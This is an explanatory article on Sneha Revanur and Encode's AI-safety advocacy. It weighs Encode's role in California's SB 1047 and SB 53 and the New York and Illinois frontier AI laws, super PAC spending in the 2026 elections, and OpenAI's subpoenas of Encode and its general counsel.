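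The November results fit her prediction better. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Hashim says it was the only competitive race the group entered that night. In October, Hashim and Irwin had already reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) that the group had received no new donations in the previous quarter.

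Revanur was right that Leading the Future was weaker than it looked, but the election didn't show why. Democrats won by a landslide, so Graham might have lost even if nobody had mentioned AI. AI safety and populist groups also outspent the industry's side, $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to Gage.

### Power in the executive branch

Revanur told Qureshi that the 2028 presidential election could be the most important in history because the winner might control superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. She expected the executive branch to be the first to grasp how powerful AI was, and to leave Congress and the courts uninformed. She wanted to help legislators and judges adopt AI faster so that the executive branch would not be the only one using it.

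Six years earlier she had campaigned against a law that would have given risk scores a larger role in California's courts. The two positions are compatible if judges use AI to keep up with the government but not to decide who stays in jail. She did not make that distinction in the interview. Her earlier warning that busy officials defer to software because it is efficient also applies to judges who use chatbots.

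## Disputes over her record: the state laws and OpenAI

Encode's website lists eight "recent wins", and the first three are state laws on frontier AI. It is hard to tell how much Encode contributed to them, or whether they are strong enough to matter. California's law also brought Revanur into conflict with OpenAI, which demanded Encode's private documents while legislators were still debating the bill.

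### From a veto to three laws

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the bill Revanur testified for in 2024. Encode Justice was one of its three cosponsors, outside organizations that formally back a California bill and help negotiate its text. In *Governor Newsom’s Chance to Lead on AI Safety*, an op-ed she wrote with the actor Jason George, Revanur compared the bill's testing rules to the tests that keep electric car batteries from exploding. According to the Guardian opinion piece *Newsom vetoes landmark AI safety bill backed by Californians*, about two-thirds of each chamber voted for the bill, while Google, Meta and OpenAI fought it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models.

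Newsom then asked a group of experts for a better approach. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener put many of their recommendations into SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. Encode cosponsored the bill with the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026.

The laws differ mainly in whether an outside body must audit the companies, and accounts of New York's law conflict on this. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York's law requires a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to be covered. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the Illinois audit requirement the first.

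| Bill | Main requirement | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Test the most powerful models for catastrophic risks and take reasonable precautions, or face liability | A new state board would have set auditing standards |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and protect some whistleblowers | None |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Disclose safety measures and report serious incidents within 72 hours | One, according to Dougherty |
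| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Every year from 2028 |

### How much credit Encode deserves

Qureshi put to Revanur the skeptical argument that a law might have passed whatever Encode did, because SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047 and reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) had made people more alarmed about AI by 2025. Revanur agreed with much of this. She said that there was already "some ambient anxiety" in Sacramento and that the bill's "core bones" came from the experts' report.

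She replied that the work on SB 1047 had produced results a year late. She said Encode had brought in labor unions and Hollywood actors and built a working relationship with Wiener's office, and the bill had drawn enough attention for Newsom to convene the experts. Her last point is well supported, because the veto led directly to the expert group, whose report led to SB 53. Encode's own contribution to SB 1047 is less certain. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, credits the three cosponsors together with "much of its specifics and support". Revanur also conceded that SB 1047 may have required too much too soon, so its effects may not all have been helpful.

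More specifically, she claimed that SB 53 covers internal deployment, the use of a model inside a company, mainly because Encode negotiated hard against companies that wanted it excluded. This coverage matters because, as she pointed out, the most capable models are often not public.

The legislature's analysis confirms part of her account. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill just before the final votes. The bill required large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and to send summaries of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The provision stayed in the bill, but the committee lists it among the parts that legislators narrowed "to address opposition concerns." An earlier version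 had made the assessments public, and the final one kept them confidential.

Revanur also described the provision rather generously, saying it gave lab employees a secure channel for warning the state about internal deployments. The committee describes the confidential channel as one for the companies' own summaries. Separate whistleblower protections cover only employees whose jobs involve critical safety risks.

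None of this shows who saved the provision. The San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's office which people and organizations took part in the late amendments, and a spokesperson replied that the office was "unable to answer these questions". The legislature does not publish that information online. Wiener's legislative director, Severiano Christian, did not reply to the reporters either. He is apparently the Seve Christian who has since joined Encode. The move suggests Encode worked closely with Wiener's office, but it also means one of the best witnesses to the amendments now works for Encode.

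California would probably have passed some kind of transparency law in 2025 without Encode. The governor had commissioned the report that the bill drew on, and Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would regulate, supported it. Encode is more likely to have influenced the bill's details, and correspondence from the negotiations could show whether it influenced how the bill treated internal deployment.

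Encode claims a smaller role outside California. It says it "formally sponsored" SB 53 but only "helped pass" the other two laws, and Revanur told Qureshi that outside groups rarely get such an inside role in other states. Encode says it appeared beside Governor JB Pritzker when he signed the Illinois law. But Dougherty, reporting on the ceremony, lists Scott Wisor of Secure AI among the advocates who helped shape the bill and does not mention Encode.

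### Whether modest laws hold back stronger ones

Amendments weakened SB 53 considerably as it moved through the legislature. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and ended whistleblower protection for contractors. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that if this was the only AI safety law California ever signed, it was "nowhere near good enough".

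Encode publicly defended at least one of these compromises, the narrower whistleblower rules. Sunny Gandhi told the same newspaper that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies, and that Encode took the companies' concern for their trade secrets seriously.

Critics also worry that a weak law becomes the model for others. Newsom called SB 53, which Encode cosponsored, a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In New York, OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the RAISE Act into line with California's law, the San Francisco Public Press reports. She then sent legislators a draft that replaced their whole bill with wording taken almost entirely from SB 53. The bill's sponsors had to defend its stronger provisions, and they kept some of them.

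Revanur's best evidence is Illinois, whose legislature had passed the audit requirement the day before she spoke to Qureshi. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2028, as the start date for the audits, two years before the audits California dropped would have started. The trade group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Even so, the House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

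The audits have a serious limit, though. They test whether a company complies with its own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. Wisor told Dougherty that a company could follow its safety plan completely and still release something risky. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to take reasonable precautions and making them liable for a catastrophe if they didn't.

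OpenAI's support for the Illinois law can also be read in two ways. Qureshi noted that the company had opposed third-party audits at the time of SB 53, so its position had moved toward Encode's. But an OpenAI representative told Illinois senators that the company wanted the three states to advance "aligned frameworks", and a company that can accept these laws has good reason to support them and then resist anything stricter.

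So far Revanur has the better of this argument, at least on audits. The companies seem to have expected, as she did, that SB 53 would lead to heavier rules. Albergotti (2025) wrote in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that they opposed even this modest bill for that reason. The real test will be whether Congress replaces the state laws, and with what. A federal law no stronger than SB 53 would prove the critics largely right, while one that started from the Illinois audits would support Revanur.

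### The OpenAI subpoenas

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company over its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. Around the start of 2025, Encode filed an amicus brief (a submission from an outside party) that supported some of his arguments. Revanur said the plan seemed to go against OpenAI's founding charter.

*OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas that August, one on Encode and one on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered the second to Calvin's home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Revanur told Qureshi that serving a general counsel individually was "very much nonstandard". She and her colleagues worried that their conversations with legislators would leak during the final negotiations over SB 53.

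The subpoenas were in the news by September, but Calvin waited until Newsom signed the bill to give his full account. On October 10 he wrote on X that OpenAI had used the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reports that Encode had refused to hand over any documents and had heard nothing since.

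Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas were routine and that Encode had joined an ongoing lawsuit on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He also said that deputies often deliver legal papers part-time, and that someone had called Calvin to arrange a time.

Kwon then published the nine requests for documents. *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by thezvi that is highly critical of OpenAI, reproduces them in full. Most are about Musk, his companies or Meta, but three are much broader, covering all of Encode's funding sources, everything it had on OpenAI's governance, and "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53". Kwon called this standard language that lawyers later narrow. That could explain the word "all", but OpenAI could have asked about Musk's role in the bill without requesting everything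 else Encode had on it.

OpenAI also subpoenaed other critics. Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee and litigator, pointed out that three of the subpoenaed groups had not filed briefs in the Musk case but had campaigned against the restructuring. Page had worked with several of the groups, so he was not neutral, but his point undermines Kwon's explanation that Encode attracted attention by joining the lawsuit. Kwon answered that groups such as the Midas Project had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring.

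The requests were broader than OpenAI's stated purpose required, though that does not prove its leaders meant to intimidate anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. OpenAI's instructions to those lawyers would show whether its leaders intended intimidation. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

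Kwon also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Before Newsom signed the bill, however, OpenAI had urged him to treat companies as compliant if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had joined the European Union's code of practice. Calvin told Goldman that this could have exempted the major developers from key requirements.

### Revanur's conciliatory statement

Revanur's statement on Twitter was much gentler. In the text Qureshi quoted to her, Revanur called OpenAI's concerns about collusion reasonable and said the company "wants to be a force for good" and that its critics target it disproportionately. Qureshi thought Revanur sounded intimidated and seemed to be trying to appease OpenAI.

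Revanur answered that she had also said in the statement that OpenAI's conduct fell well below the standard it should meet. She wanted to publicize the incident without ruling out future cooperation, because Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists in every state where it worked on a bill. She said the company's later support for the Illinois law had "somewhat vindicated" this approach.

OpenAI's change of position in Illinois is weak evidence for that. Revanur attributed the change partly to pressure from OpenAI's employees and partly to the failure of its earlier political strategy. She thought good-faith criticism from groups like Encode might also have helped, but OpenAI could well have changed course after a harsher statement.

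The charge of appeasement goes too far, because Encode gave up no documents and Calvin made his accusations in public. In September, Revanur had called claims of a link to Musk "ridiculous and baseless" in her interview with Chabria. But she did concede that it was reasonable to suspect collusion. If so, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk, which weakens Calvin's charge that the lawsuit was only a pretext. She could have stayed open to engaging with OpenAI without conceding this.

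### Who pays for Encode

Calvin said that Musk does not fund Encode and that nobody there had ever spoken to him. OpenAI has produced no good evidence to the contrary. It was suspicious of another group, CANI, partly because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. According to The Decoder, the owners told reporters they had named the company after the street, which used to be Tesla Street.

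Encode lists seven institutional funders, including the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, its partner on the 2023 licensing letter. It also has individual donors, but the list does not include their names or how much anyone gave. Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and "executives at top AI companies".

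Kwon was therefore right that Encode's public list is incomplete, although Page said the court brief had included funding information. The rule on donations also has gaps, since it mentions neither investors in AI companies nor foundations whose money came from the industry. Still, it rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest, and nothing public suggests that Encode has broken it.

Revanur described Encode to Chabria as a "balanced, objective, thoughtful third party" that acts as a watchdog. Encode appears to be independent of the AI companies, but it is hardly neutral, since it sponsors bills and takes sides in a lawsuit. Some of its money also comes from organizations that want stricter AI rules, such as the Future of Life Institute.

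Investors have attacked the funding of AI safety groups more generally. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported David Sacks's claim that "propaganda money" from the foundation Open Philanthropy had paid for a global campaign warning of "Godlike" AI. As evidence, he cited polling in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. A gap between two such different countries is very weak evidence of the effect of one foundation's grants. Encode does not name Open Philanthropy among its funders.

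Chabria's column that September was about attacks that were more personal. She wrote that "some big tech bros" wished Revanur would shut up about AI's dangers, but did not name or quote them. The only insult she reported was "backpack kids", a name for Revanur's group. Lea-Ann Tratten, a lobbyist paid by Encode, told her that lawmakers had once dismissed the group too but now gave it "an equal seat at the table". Tratten had an interest in saying so, but OpenAI evidently took the group seriously enough to subpoena it.
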